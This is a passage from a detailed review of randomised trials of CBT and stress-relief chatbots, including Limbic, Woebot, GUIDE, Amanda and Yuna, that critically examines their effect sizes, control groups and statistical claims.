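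Software that Limbic calls a cognitive layer checks the user's messages to the LLM, and checks the LLM's replies before the user sees them. If a message contains signs of a crisis, the layer directs the user to crisis services. If the user asks for therapeutic information, the layer retrieves an answer from a store of approved material, so the LLM does not make one up.

Limbic's CBT therapists wrote the workbook for the trial and modelled it on materials from NHS Talking Therapies, a public psychological therapy service. It presented the same lessons and exercises in the same order, as text, pictures and blank boxes. People could read it on a phone, tablet or computer, or print it.

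The app also had a to-do list and a progress tracker, and the workbook had neither. The trial therefore tests the whole app against the workbook and does not isolate the effect of generative delivery, although McFadyen and colleagues write that it does. A scripted app with the same list and tracker might have kept people's attention nearly as well.

### More use, similar improvement

| | App | Workbook |
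| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use in six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week 1 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Minutes of use in week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| GAD-7 at start | 9.15 | 10.13 |
| Change in GAD-7 | −2.46 | −3.13 |
| PHQ-9 at start | 9.87 | 10.67 |
| Change in PHQ-9 | −2.67 | −2.68 |

App users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it, differences of about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. These figures come from automatic logs, which miss the use of printed workbooks. A tenth of the workbook group printed theirs at some point, but this is unlikely to account for the whole 45-minute difference in time spent.

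Both groups used their material very little. An hour in six weeks is ten minutes a week, and the average app user opened the app fewer than ten times, compared with 24 if they had opened it four times a week. The researchers analysed 209 people in the workbook group after excluding nine who had been exposed to both versions. Only 90 of the 209 viewed the workbook for at least five minutes and reached the sixth page, where the first exercise appears.

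We also can't tell how much of their hour app users spent on CBT. About 82% sent at least one message in the open chat, while 67% started an exercise. McFadyen and colleagues had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but measured minutes of use instead because they could not tell which exercises workbook users had looked at. People clearly used the app for longer than the workbook, but this doesn't show that app users filled in more thought records.

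The extra use did not bring extra relief. Depression scores fell by practically the same amount in both groups, and anxiety scores fell slightly more with the workbook. The standard deviation of individual changes in GAD-7 was about 4.0 points, which gives an unadjusted between-group effect size of

d (between) = (3.13 − 2.46) ÷ 4.0 = 0.17

in the workbook's favour. This probably overstates the workbook's lead, because the workbook group started with GAD-7 scores 0.98 points higher. The researchers randomised people only after they had filled in the first questionnaires, so the gap is essentially bad luck, of a size that would turn up in about one trial in a hundred. If two readings correlate at 0.6, as in the earlier example of regression to the mean, the workbook group should have improved by an extra 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.39 points from its higher start alone. That leaves 0.28 points, or an effect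 size of 0.07.

The same correction for the PHQ-9, on which the workbook group started 0.80 points higher, gives an effect of 0.07 in the app's favour. On the GAD-7, which measures anxiety, the workbook group improved slightly more and the app group finished with a slightly lower average, about 6.7 against 7.0, but neither difference means much.

The researchers' own analysis used all the weekly scores and found no reliable difference in how fast they fell in the two groups. Over six weeks, GAD-7 scores fell an estimated 0.19 points more with the workbook, and PHQ-9 scores fell an estimated 0.31 points more with the app. At the end of the confidence intervals that most favours the app, its advantage is 0.37 points on the GAD-7 and 0.92 points on the PHQ-9, or effect sizes of about 0.1 and 0.2. A medium-sized benefit over the workbook is therefore very unlikely for people like these who use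 the app as little as they did. Sleep and daily functioning also improved similarly in both groups.

McFadyen and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The results were about six times as probable if the groups improved equally as if they did not, for both anxiety (5.99) and depression (5.86). The researchers interpreted this as moderate evidence that the groups were equivalent. However, the calculation depends on which differences are considered plausible, and the default setting they used gives substantial weight to medium and large ones. The result is good evidence against a difference of 0.5 but much weaker evidence against one of 0.1. The calculation also includes only the 414 people who completed the final questionnaire.

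### Equal to the workbook, but was the workbook any good?

The protocol described a non-inferiority trial, but the researchers analysed it as a superiority trial, and the published introduction states the hypothesis that the app would do better. Superiority is harder to show, and the app did not show it on symptoms, so the switch did not rescue a disappointing result. However, nobody formally tested whether the app was non-inferior, and the paper gives no margin, so readers must choose one. With a margin of one GAD-7 point, the app passes on the weekly analysis, where the worst plausible result is 0.75 points behind the workbook, but fails on the raw changes, where the interval reaches nearly 1.4 points.

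The lack of a waitlist group is more serious. If both groups improved only because time passed, then the app matched a workbook that did nothing. McFadyen and colleagues argue against this because scores fell by about 2.7 points, more than is typical on waitlists, and people who used their material more improved faster. But more motivated people may both use more of the material and recover sooner. The comparison with waitlists also depends on which trial's waitlist is used. Depression scores on the Therabot trial's waitlist fell about as far in four weeks as they did in either group here in six, although the Therabot participants had to have clinically significant symptoms, so their scores had more room to fall.

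The researchers screened people several days before the trial and measured their symptoms again at the start, so part of the regression to the mean had probably already happened by then, which supports their case. But more than half of the workbook group barely looked at the workbook, and the group still improved as much as the app users. A few minutes with a PDF is unlikely to have produced a three-point drop in anxiety. Time, the weekly questionnaires and the feeling of being looked after by a study probably account for much of the drop.

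### The people who chose guided sessions

McFadyen and colleagues found that app users who did more guided sessions had larger improvements in anxiety and daily functioning. No other feature showed such a link. The researchers suggest that targeted guidance towards features like this one might turn the extra use into relief.

The researchers then compared 94 people who had used guided sessions with the 90 workbook users who had actually read the workbook. Anxiety, depression and sleep improved at similar rates in both groups. The only difference was in daily functioning, where the guided-session users gained about 2.2 points more over six weeks on a 40-point scale. So the advantage in anxiety appeared only in comparison with other app users. The abstract reports it in the same sentence as the gain in wellbeing, and someone skimming could easily take both as advantages over the workbook.

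App users chose whether to take guided sessions, and under a third completed one. Each session took about eleven minutes, and people willing to spend that time talking through a problem may well have been readier to change to begin with. McFadyen and colleagues adjusted for total time in the app but acknowledge that motivation could still explain the result. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and testing four features against four outcomes gave sixteen chances of a false positive.

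The researchers' own planning shows how misleading such comparisons can be. To decide how many people to recruit, they looked at 240 patients in an NHS therapy service that offered Limbic Care. Patients who had chosen to log in to the app differed from those who never did by 0.8 GAD-7 points in how much they improved. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but found none. The patients also had a therapist, unlike the trial participants, but self-selection is the likely explanation for the different results. The researchers say a future trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning which users get access to guided sessions.

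App users rated their material as easier to use (d = 0.40) and more personal (d = 0.56) than workbook users did, but they did not find it more useful or more satisfying. Adverse events were about as common in both groups. Five of the six authors are Limbic employees and the sixth is a paid consultant. Limbic produced both the app and the workbook. This conflict of interest is much less of a reason to doubt a finding of no clear difference than it would be to doubt a large advantage for the app.

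### Woebot with and without generated text

Two versions of one chatbot can be almost identical except for who or what wrote the replies, which makes for a closer comparison than a workbook and an app. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, compared two such versions of Woebot, the CBT chatbot that had helped new mothers with symptoms. They randomly assigned 160 US adults to use either a scripted version (79 people) or a version with generated text (81 people) for two weeks in October and November 2023.

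Both versions led the user through the same steps. Woebot first asked how the person was feeling. If the answer was negative, it asked about the problem, restated it and checked that the restatement was correct. It then offered a cognitive restructuring exercise called Thought Challenger. People in a good mood got a gratitude journal instead.

In the generative version, an LLM supplied text for these steps. Most steps used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. Filters screened every message before it reached the LLM and every reply before it reached the user, so users could not chat freely with the model. In a published example, a user mentions a stressful day and feeling depressed. The program replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down and asks whether that is right. The user answers "pretty much".

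| | Generative Woebot | Scripted Woebot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at the end (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot on day 3 (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems restated to the user's satisfaction | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Days on which people used it | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

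The bond score comes from a questionnaire on the working alliance, the relationship between therapist and client that psychotherapy researchers consider important for successful therapy. The bond was equally strong with both versions by the end.

The one striking difference is in what the researchers call empathic listening, measured by how often users confirmed that Woebot had understood their problem. Generated text did far better than the scripted version, which misread the problem nearly a third of the time. Still, a confirmed paraphrase is weak evidence of empathy, and the better paraphrases did not lead to a stronger bond or more satisfaction.

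Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may be more efficient, since it understood people better in fewer messages. The figures only partly support this. Dividing messages by sessions gives about 25 per session with generated text and 27 with scripts, so the main difference is that people started fewer sessions with generated text, perhaps because they needed fewer or were less interested. Generated text did not increase use here as the Limbic app did, which is another hint that the to-do list, the open chat or other parts of that app mattered as well as the LLM.

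This trial has one clear advantage over the Limbic trial, in which participants could tell whether they had a chatbot or a PDF. Here, participants did not know which version of the chatbot they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group guessed their version correctly. If they could choose only between those two versions, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative one, so hopes about AI should have affected both groups' ratings about equally.

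The trial cannot show whether generated text relieves symptoms better, because the published outcomes include no measure of depression or anxiety. Participants did not need to have symptoms to enrol, so many may have had little to improve. With about 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, and the researchers did not design this one to test for differences. It lasted only two weeks, and both versions offered only one CBT exercise and the journal. Campellone and colleagues all worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the study. The LLM they used is now several generations old. A current one would write better replies, but the old one already restated 98% of problems correctly, which leaves little room for improvement on the one measure where it did better.

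### Automated comments on a web course

Two other trials kept a web-based CBT course the same and varied the responses to people's written exercises. In the larger trial, *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults aged 20 to 60 to a course with automated comments (396 people), the same course without them (397) or a waitlist (394). The course had six weekly sessions, each with a 15-minute video and a seven-column thought record.

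An older language-processing system, not an LLM, wrote the comments, drawing on 28,718 earlier records from Japanese users. When someone filled in the thought record, an animated character responded with sympathy or gave advice, for instance if the user had entered a feeling where a thought belonged. In the other version, the same character gave only neutral responses such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups that the course used the latest technology, but not which version they had.

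So and colleagues found no benefit from the comments for depression. Three months after the course, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.37 with comments, 7.17 without them and 7.86 on the waitlist. The 0.20-point difference between the two courses favoured the one without comments, though the data are compatible with an advantage of perhaps half a point for the comments. The course itself did little better than the waitlist, with an effect size of 0.13 without comments and 0.10 with them. Neither was statistically significant, although a previous trial of the same course had found an effect size of 0.65 with 60 people per group. Most participants had mild symptoms, with an average starting score of 8.7. Only about half did the exercise even in the first week, so the trial was unlikely to show whether comments make the course work better.

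The comments did keep people taking part for longer. By week six, about 30% of the plain group and a little over 40% of the group with comments still did the weekly exercise. The odds of taking part fell by about 25% a week without comments and by about 8% with them. The odds ratio of 1.23 in the abstract is the ratio between these weekly trends, so it does not mean that people with comments had 23% higher odds of taking part in any given week.

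The researchers credit the sympathetic comments in particular, because people who received one in week one had ten times the odds of continuing. But only people who did the first exercise could receive a comment, and the analysis compared them with everyone else, including people who had already stopped. Someone who does the exercise in week one is more likely to do it in week two with or without a sympathetic comment, so the ten-fold figure is weak evidence that the comments helped. The difference between the randomised groups is more reliable.

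So and colleagues also analysed people who had at least mild symptoms and had completed three or more sessions. In this subgroup, only the plain course beat the waitlist at week seven, by 1.08 points. Three months later, only the course with comments had a lower share of people scoring 10 or more. The researchers suggest that sympathy may work slowly, as they believe some relationship-based therapies do. A simpler explanation is chance, since the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned and the result changes with the date and the measure.

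This trial's waitlist group is also relevant to the Limbic result. Its average PHQ-9 score fell by only about half a point over seven weeks, in people recruited from an online research panel with scores not far below those of the Limbic participants. Limbic's fall of 2.7 points looks like real relief compared with this waitlist, but like no benefit compared with Therabot's. Neither group can replace the waitlist that the Limbic trial lacked.

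*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested a current LLM in Sweden with a much stronger course. The trial gave 220 adults with social anxiety nine web modules over nine weeks, including the exposure exercises that most chatbots leave out, and put another 43 on a waitlist. About once a week, 88 of the 220 received written feedback on their homework from an LLM, and another 88 received it from human therapists. The other 44 worked alone. A psychologist read every LLM message before it was sent and changed none of them.

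People who took the course scored 13.6 points lower than the waitlist on a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire, a large effect size of 1.23. Feedback made no detectable difference. People who received it ended 0.96 points worse than those who worked alone (d = 0.09), with a confidence interval from 4.7 points better to 6.6 points worse.

That comparison pools the LLM's feedback with the therapists'. A rougher comparison for the LLM alone uses the average final scores, which were 28.2 points with its feedback and 24.4 without any feedback. The LLM group did 3.8 points worse, but that difference is uncertain by roughly 6.5 points in either direction, because only 48 people in the LLM group and 20 in the group without feedback supplied scores. Fewer than half of the people working alone filled in the final questionnaire, and if those who gave up had done badly, the self-help group would look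 better than it was. The trial also stopped early, with 263 of the 480 people planned. It is therefore only weak evidence that feedback is unnecessary, though it demonstrates well how much a well-built course can do without a chatbot.

### What a decisive trial would need

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, lists a 2023 trial of the Chinese chatbot Emohaa that addressed nearly the same question. Over eight weeks, the trial compared a scripted CBT chatbot, the same chatbot with a generative companion for emotional support, and a waitlist. This is a good design because it adds open conversation while keeping the exercises the same. But the companion ran on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so even a clear result would not carry over to today's products.

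Another review, *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, found that only four of 16 AI-delivered CBT programs reduced depression more than their control groups in analyses that included everyone randomised. All four were rule-based. Generated text therefore still has no established benefit. However, this count doesn't show that scripts work better, because whether a result reaches significance depends heavily on the trial's size and control group.

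If the Limbic result is a guide, any average benefit of a chatbot over the same exercises on paper is likely to be below 0.2 standard deviations. A simple two-group trial needs about 390 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 1,570 to detect an effect of 0.1. An effect of 0.1 would be less than half a point on the GAD-7. No individual user would notice that, but it could still matter to a service with hundreds of thousands of users if the chatbot cost no more than the workbook. The trial would also need a waitlist or questionnaires-only group, to show that the exercises work for the people it recruits, and a scripted app with the same reminders and to-do list as the chatbot, so that the LLM is the only difference.

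## What do the trials on stress itself show?

Researchers who test mental health chatbots usually focus on depression or anxiety and include a stress questionnaire as a secondary measure. Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*, collected 34 controlled studies that measured stress, but it was the main outcome in only about six of them (17%).

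Stress is also harder to define than the symptoms on the PHQ-9. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, separate situational stress from perceived stress. Situational stress is the tension a person feels about a specific problem, such as a quarrel with a colleague. The PSS-10 measures perceived stress over the past month. One session can hardly change that score, so researchers who test single sessions usually ask about one situation, while those who run trials of several weeks tend to use the PSS-10. A few ask only how stressed people feel at that moment.

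### How GUIDE builds a session

A single-session intervention is a structured activity, typically 10 to 20 minutes long, that is meant to help even if the person never comes back. The best test of an LLM-based single-session intervention is a trial of GUIDE, a web-based system from Stanford University and the University of Toronto. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes how GUIDE writes a new CBT activity for each user and chooses its format. Most digital tools can change the wording for each user but have one fixed format, such as the boxes of a thought record, so they still ask people to type when they are too tired to do so.

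GUIDE starts with five questions about what the situation is, what makes it difficult, how it affects the user, how much control they feel they have, and their current circumstances. Users can type or speak. An LLM checks each answer and may ask one follow-up question if something is missing. It then writes a two-paragraph summary, which the user can correct.

The LLM drafts three candidate activities from this summary. Each must use at least three details from the person's account and combine work on a thought, such as weighing the evidence for a worry, with a practical step, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation aloud. The researchers asked for several candidates because in early tests the LLM kept proposing emotional reflection and neglected the rest of CBT.

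An LLM judge then compares the three drafts and scores each from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including safe sequencing, everyday feasibility and whether the activity lets the person make some small progress. The draft with the highest total wins.

GUIDE then chooses the format in the same way. The LLM drafts three ways of presenting the winning activity, using a fixed set of building blocks such as text boxes, multiple-choice questions, audio messages, images and timers. The judge scores them on seven criteria, such as clarity and how well the format suits the activity, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. For someone who dreads a presentation, the result might be a short audio message that retells the situation from an outsider's point of view, a text box for writing a fairer prediction of how it will go, and a five-minute timer for drafting the first slide.

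GPT-4.1 both drafted the candidates and judged them. To check its judging, the researchers asked two experts to pick the best of the same three candidates in 40 sessions without knowing the model's choice. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.67 for activities and 0.69 for formats on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more (0.75 and 0.77). The model's choices are therefore roughly in line with an expert's, but nobody has shown that the activities experts prefer reduce stress more than the ones they reject.

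### The comparison tool

The control group also used an LLM tool, a version of a cognitive restructuring program that the non-profit Mental Health America has offered online to large numbers of people. Users first describe the situation and their thought about it. The program then ranks 13 common thinking traps by how likely each is to apply, and the user selects up to three. Finally, the program suggests fairer thoughts, which the user can accept, edit or replace with their own.

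This is a demanding comparison because the control group did a real CBT exercise, "catch it, check it, change it", with an LLM helping at each step and suggestions tailored to their own words. But everyone in the group went through the same three stages in the same order, and none of them got a breathing exercise, a timer or a plan for the next day.

### What the GUIDE trial found

The researchers recruited students from one undergraduate computing course and gave them a 2% bonus on their course mark for taking part. The analysis covers 237 students, 122 with GUIDE and 115 with the control tool. Their average age was about 21 and three quarters were men. On the PSS-10, 163 had moderate stress and 45 had high stress, but the researchers used that questionnaire only to describe the students at the start. The main outcome was a single question, "How stressful is the situation you are thinking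 about?", which students answered on a scale from 1 to 5 before and after the session. GUIDE sessions took 18.6 minutes on average, including nearly a minute of waiting while the system wrote the activity.

| | GUIDE | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress about the situation at start (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.84 |
| Fall in stress by the end of the session | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| User experience (−2 to 2) | 0.49 | 0.33 |
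| Activity felt personalised (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| Enjoyed the activity (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.16 |
| Would use a similar activity again (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 2.90 |

Stress fell by 0.30 points more with GUIDE than with the control tool, a between-group effect size of 0.39. The average difference would be the same if three in ten GUIDE users rated their problem one step lower than they would have with the control tool and the rest gave the same answer. Given the group sizes, the true effect size could plausibly be between about 0.13 and 0.65. The difference in user experience was smaller (d = 0.27).

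The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only whether GUIDE did better and halve the p-value when the difference is in the expected direction. They reported p = 0.02 for stress and p = 0.04 for user experience, both consistent with a correction for all ten outcomes they measured. A two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.03 for stress and 0.08 for user experience, so only the stress result would remain significant. In a regression that adjusted for starting stress, age, gender and other characteristics, GUIDE's advantage on stress was still 0.28 points, but its advantage on user experience weakened.

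Students did not find GUIDE more personalised than the control tool, although GUIDE was designed to personalise everything. This may be because the control tool also worked from their own words, or because parts of a GUIDE session felt generic. One student was given a breathing exercise before writing a plan and did not see how the exercise related to the problem. Another, however, liked that the activity had them spend time on a specific topic from their syllabus before reflecting on their progress.

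### What the GUIDE trial leaves open

Both groups used an LLM, so the trial didn't test whether an LLM relieves stress better than a printed thought record. It also had no group without help, and stress about a problem may ease after 20 minutes just because the person has written it down. The trial does show that two LLM tools based on CBT can differ by about as much as chatbots in general differ from control groups.

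It is not clear why GUIDE did better, because it differed from the control tool in its opening interview, its range of CBT techniques, its use of audio and timers, and its selection among drafts. Three quarters of GUIDE sessions included behavioural activation, which the control tool did not offer. Perhaps students benefit from doing something about a problem as well as thinking about it. If so, a fixed worksheet with a thought record and a small next step might have worked as well as GUIDE's generated format. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. They compared versions of the system with and without the scoring criteria, but only on simulated users.

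Seventeen GUIDE users did only cognitive restructuring, the same technique the control group used. Stress fell by 0.88 points in these students, against 0.35 in the control group (d = 0.74), which seems to suggest that the format helps even when the technique is the same. But GUIDE chose restructuring for them based on what they wrote, while the control tool gave it to everyone, so the GUIDE students may have had problems that restructuring suits best. The researchers rightly treat the comparison as descriptive. Within the GUIDE group, sessions with audio, images or timers did not reduce stress more than sessions without them, though there may have been too few students to detect a difference.

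The students rated their stress immediately after the session but not later. A student who feels better about an exam at the end of a session may feel as bad as before the next morning. The format was also new to them, and people tend to like new things for a while.

### Other single sessions

The employee study that distinguished situational from perceived stress tested a simpler chatbot. A hundred employees of a large US technology company each talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about a stressful situation at work, for about 23 minutes on average. The chatbot worked through 11 fixed questions. It first asked about the situation, the most troubling thought, and the feelings and behaviour that followed. It later asked whether the trigger justified such strong feelings and how the person could see it as a challenge instead of a threat. It could acknowledge answers and ask for clarification, but it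 was instructed not to suggest fairer thoughts, so users had to find their own.

Situational stress fell by 0.29 on a five-point item, from 3.38 to 3.09, which is slightly less than the drop in GUIDE's control group. The study had no control group of its own, so nobody knows how much of the drop the chatbot caused. Participants' messages also became more positive and less stressed over the conversation, but the order of the questions could explain this. A chatbot that asks first about troubles and last about new opportunities will get more cheerful answers at the end, even from someone whose stress has not changed. One participant complained of too much validation and wrote, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

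A trial of Amanda, a GPT-4o chatbot for relationship problems, had a much better comparison, a writing exercise that earlier research had found to improve relationships. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, randomised adults with a specific relationship problem to 20 to 30 minutes with Amanda or about the same time on the exercise. People doing the exercise described a recent disagreement, then wrote about it from the point of view of a neutral third party who wants the best for everyone. They also wrote about what would make this view hard to take and how they could manage it over the next two weeks.

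The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better because they expected a responsive chatbot to engage people more. Both groups improved by similar amounts on 13 of 14 outcomes over two weeks. Distress about the problem, the outcome closest to situational stress, fell from 3.92 to 3.20 with Amanda and from 3.50 to 2.82 with writing, on a scale from 0 to 6. Amanda's only advantage was on a measure of withdrawing when one's partner wants to talk. It appeared right after the session and was gone two weeks later. With 14 outcomes, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

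According to the abstract, the writing group had lower distress overall, but that gap existed before either group started. The comparison reasonably supports the conclusion that both methods work about equally well, because about 120 people per group completed the follow-up, enough to make a difference of more than about 0.25 standard deviations unlikely on most outcomes. The claim that both methods work is weaker, because this trial, like Limbic's, had no untreated group. The analysis also left out anyone who did not finish their session or had technical trouble with the chatbot, so it may overstate how well Amanda works.

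Amanda was instructed to reflect, validate and ask questions, and to give no advice for at least ten exchanges. It was not instructed to test the person's interpretation, whereas people doing the writing exercise were asked directly for a new one. Amanda did no better than four written prompts, and the Limbic app similarly did no better than its workbook.

The chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) follows a stricter plan and is designed to counter the tendency of LLMs to agree with users. One call to a Claude model writes the reply, and a separate call checks whether the conversation has reached certain milestones. The chatbot can't move past the second of its four phases until it has identified a limiting belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then helps the user consider other explanations and put any new view into words.

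Menzel and colleagues randomised 254 adults in the US and UK to one chatbot session of about 20 minutes or to questionnaires only. The outcome was a 16-item scale of distress about a breakup, so this trial too measured distress about one situation. After seven days, scores had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. The effect size was 0.70 using the standard deviation of changes, but would be about 0.5 using the standard deviation of starting scores.

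After about a month, the effect size had fallen to 0.26. The chatbot group's scores were still 9.8 points below where they started, but the control group's had fallen by 7.3 points. The chatbot seems to have sped up a recovery that was happening anyway. A few better weeks are worth having for someone in distress, but a trial that stops after a week would greatly overstate the lasting difference, and the GUIDE trial stopped after minutes.

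There are two reasons for some caution even about the first-week results. A third of participants did not complete the seven-day questionnaire. The control group had installed an app for a study of breakups and received only questions from it, which may have disappointed them.

### Programmes lasting two to four weeks

A trial can reasonably aim to lower stress over a whole month only if participants use the tool repeatedly, and the trials of this kind with LLMs are small. Hsu (2026), in *A generative AI driven interactive narrative serious game for stress relief*, tested Reverie, a game that uses GPT-5.2. The player describes a source of stress, and the game creates an imaginary scene with a character who sympathises and then asks CBT-style questions. The LLM scores each answer, giving more points for a balanced alternative thought or a small plan, and the clouds over the scene clear as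 the points add up. The character occasionally offers a breathing exercise, a matching puzzle or an exercise in noticing one's surroundings.

Hsu randomised 20 students with at least moderate stress, ten to play a game for at least 15 minutes a day for 14 days and ten to carry on as normal. Average PSS-10 scores fell from 28.9 to 25.8 in the game group and from 29.2 to 28.6 in the control group, a statistically significant difference after adjustment for starting scores (p = 0.016). The final 2.8-point gap is about one standard deviation, but with ten people per group the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. The PSS-10 also covers the past month, half of which came before anyone had played, so an effect this large would be surprising.

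The students also rated their current stress from 0 to 10 every day. The players did this after a game, so the comparison is partly between students who had just taken a break and students who had not. Players had also spent two weeks earning points for positive reinterpretations, which may have taught them what answers the researchers hoped for.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps more when it has data on the user's body. For four weeks, 60 adults in a university community talked to one of two chatbots every other day. Both ran on the same LLM, remembered earlier conversations and suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions. One also received data from a ring that records sleep, heart rate and activity, so it could mention a bad night's sleep that the user had not brought up.

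PSS-10 scores fell by 14.2% with the ring data and 3.6% without, but the difference was not significant. With 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The researchers also did not randomise participants, who joined a group largely according to which flyer they had answered. One flyer advertised the chance to try a smart ring, and people attracted by the ring may differ from those attracted by a chatbot and may expect more from the ring. Every group used a chatbot, so the study tested the value of the ring data, not the value of talking to an LLM.

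MindfulAgents uses LLMs for guided meditation instead of CBT. It asks users how they feel and how their earlier sessions went, then writes a meditation script from templates that mindfulness teachers have checked. *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reduced momentary stress in a lab study with 13 people (p = 0.020). In a later four-week study with 62 people, its users meditated more and became more mindful than users of a comparison version. The evidence on stress comes mainly from the lab study, which is too small to show how large the effect is.

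### Stress before and after each session in an app

Data from apps in everyday use cover far more people than the trials but lack a control group. Yuna is an LLM-based coach that employers offer to their staff. It prompts users to rate their stress on a slider before and after each conversation. *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 5,549 users between December 2024 and January 2026. Stress fell within sessions by an average of 0.56 standard deviations.

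This figure is a within-group change, so it includes relief that would have come without the app. The people who started with the highest stress improved the most, as regression to the mean would predict. Users had to give a rating before a session but not after it, so those who gave up on a conversation in irritation are probably missing from the results.

Yuna's data are more informative about what happens between sessions. If the relief lasted, people should start each session less stressed than the one before. They did, but only by 0.011 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The relief may have worn off, or people may have returned only when something new had upset them. The paper's title calls the improvements "immediate and sustained", but the evidence supports only "immediate". Users averaged between three and four sessions, so most did not use the app long enough for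 a lasting change to be likely.

### Pooled results for stress

The most favourable average comes from *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, the review of trials in adolescents and young adults. It pooled six trials that measured stress and found an effect size of 0.41 in favour of chatbots (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). An interval this narrow implies roughly 1,700 participants, many of whom came from a single large study that measured stress with one question. The control groups received e-books, usual care or nothing, because the review excluded trials in which the control group also used a chatbot. That rule also excludes trials like GUIDE's, which compare two LLM tools.

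*Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* found a smaller effect on stress in people with chronic pain (0.29, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.56). Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Lau and colleagues (2025), which found that AI-delivered psychological treatment had no significant effect on stress but did help with depression and anxiety.

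Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues' review is titled a meta-analysis but does not pool results, because the studies were too different from each other. In about half of its 34 studies, stress fell significantly more among chatbot users than in the control group. That is roughly the share to expect if every chatbot had a true effect of 0.4, because the typical randomised trial in the review had about 100 participants, and a trial of that size detects an effect of 0.4 only about half the time. The share would be similar if some chatbots worked well and others did not work at all.

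In several of these trials the benefit did not last. Stressbot, a chatbot designed to strengthen people's belief that they can cope, had an advantage of 0.33 after three weeks, but this had disappeared a month later. Other trials found benefits on some outcomes but not on stress. People with chronic illnesses who used the CBT chatbot Wysa became less anxious and depressed over four weeks, but their stress did not change relative to the control group. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues suggest that chatbots focus on thoughts and neglect relaxation and breathing, which act more directly on stress. An equally plausible reason is that a chatbot can't do much about a heavy workload or a debt, and the PSS-10 measures whether people feel their lives are manageable.

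The evidence for LLMs in particular is thin. Only four of the 34 studies that Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues included used one. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* (Reyes, Teo and Hartanto, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI tools that people use on their own to manage stress, 11 of them randomised trials. It summarises the findings without pooling them and excludes preprints, where many of the latest LLM studies first appear.

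Self-rating and publication bias are as much of a concern here as in the trials on depression and anxiety. Shimgekar and colleagues cite research on digital stress programmes in general, which found small to moderate benefits that shrank considerably after correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. The pooled effect of 0.41 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much a mostly scripted chatbot reduces young people's stress over a few weeks, compared with little or no help.

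## Does a purpose-built therapy chatbot do better than a general assistant?

Both tools in the GUIDE trial restricted an LLM to a CBT exercise. People who open ChatGPT with a worry don't get one unless they ask, and the makers of therapy chatbots argue that their products work better for this reason. Several research teams have now randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot or a general assistant.

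### What makes a chatbot purpose-built

Most purpose-built chatbots run on the same kind of LLM as a general assistant, and sometimes on the identical model. Developers adapt these models in five main ways, and many products combine several.

The cheapest way to turn a general assistant into a therapy chatbot is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* describes prompts that developers write together with therapists. Such a prompt gives the model a role, sets its tone, forbids it to diagnose and explains techniques such as Socratic questioning, in which a therapist's questions lead people to examine their own thoughts. If someone types that tomorrow's presentation will be a disaster, a model with these instructions should ask what makes them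 so sure before it offers advice on the presentation.

Developers can also fix the structure of a session in software, as with the breakup chatbot's four phases. They can let the model retrieve vetted material, or add classifiers that detect, for example, a sign of crisis or a particular thinking trap and steer the model's next step. The Limbic app that McFadyen and colleagues tested against a workbook uses both retrieval and classifiers.

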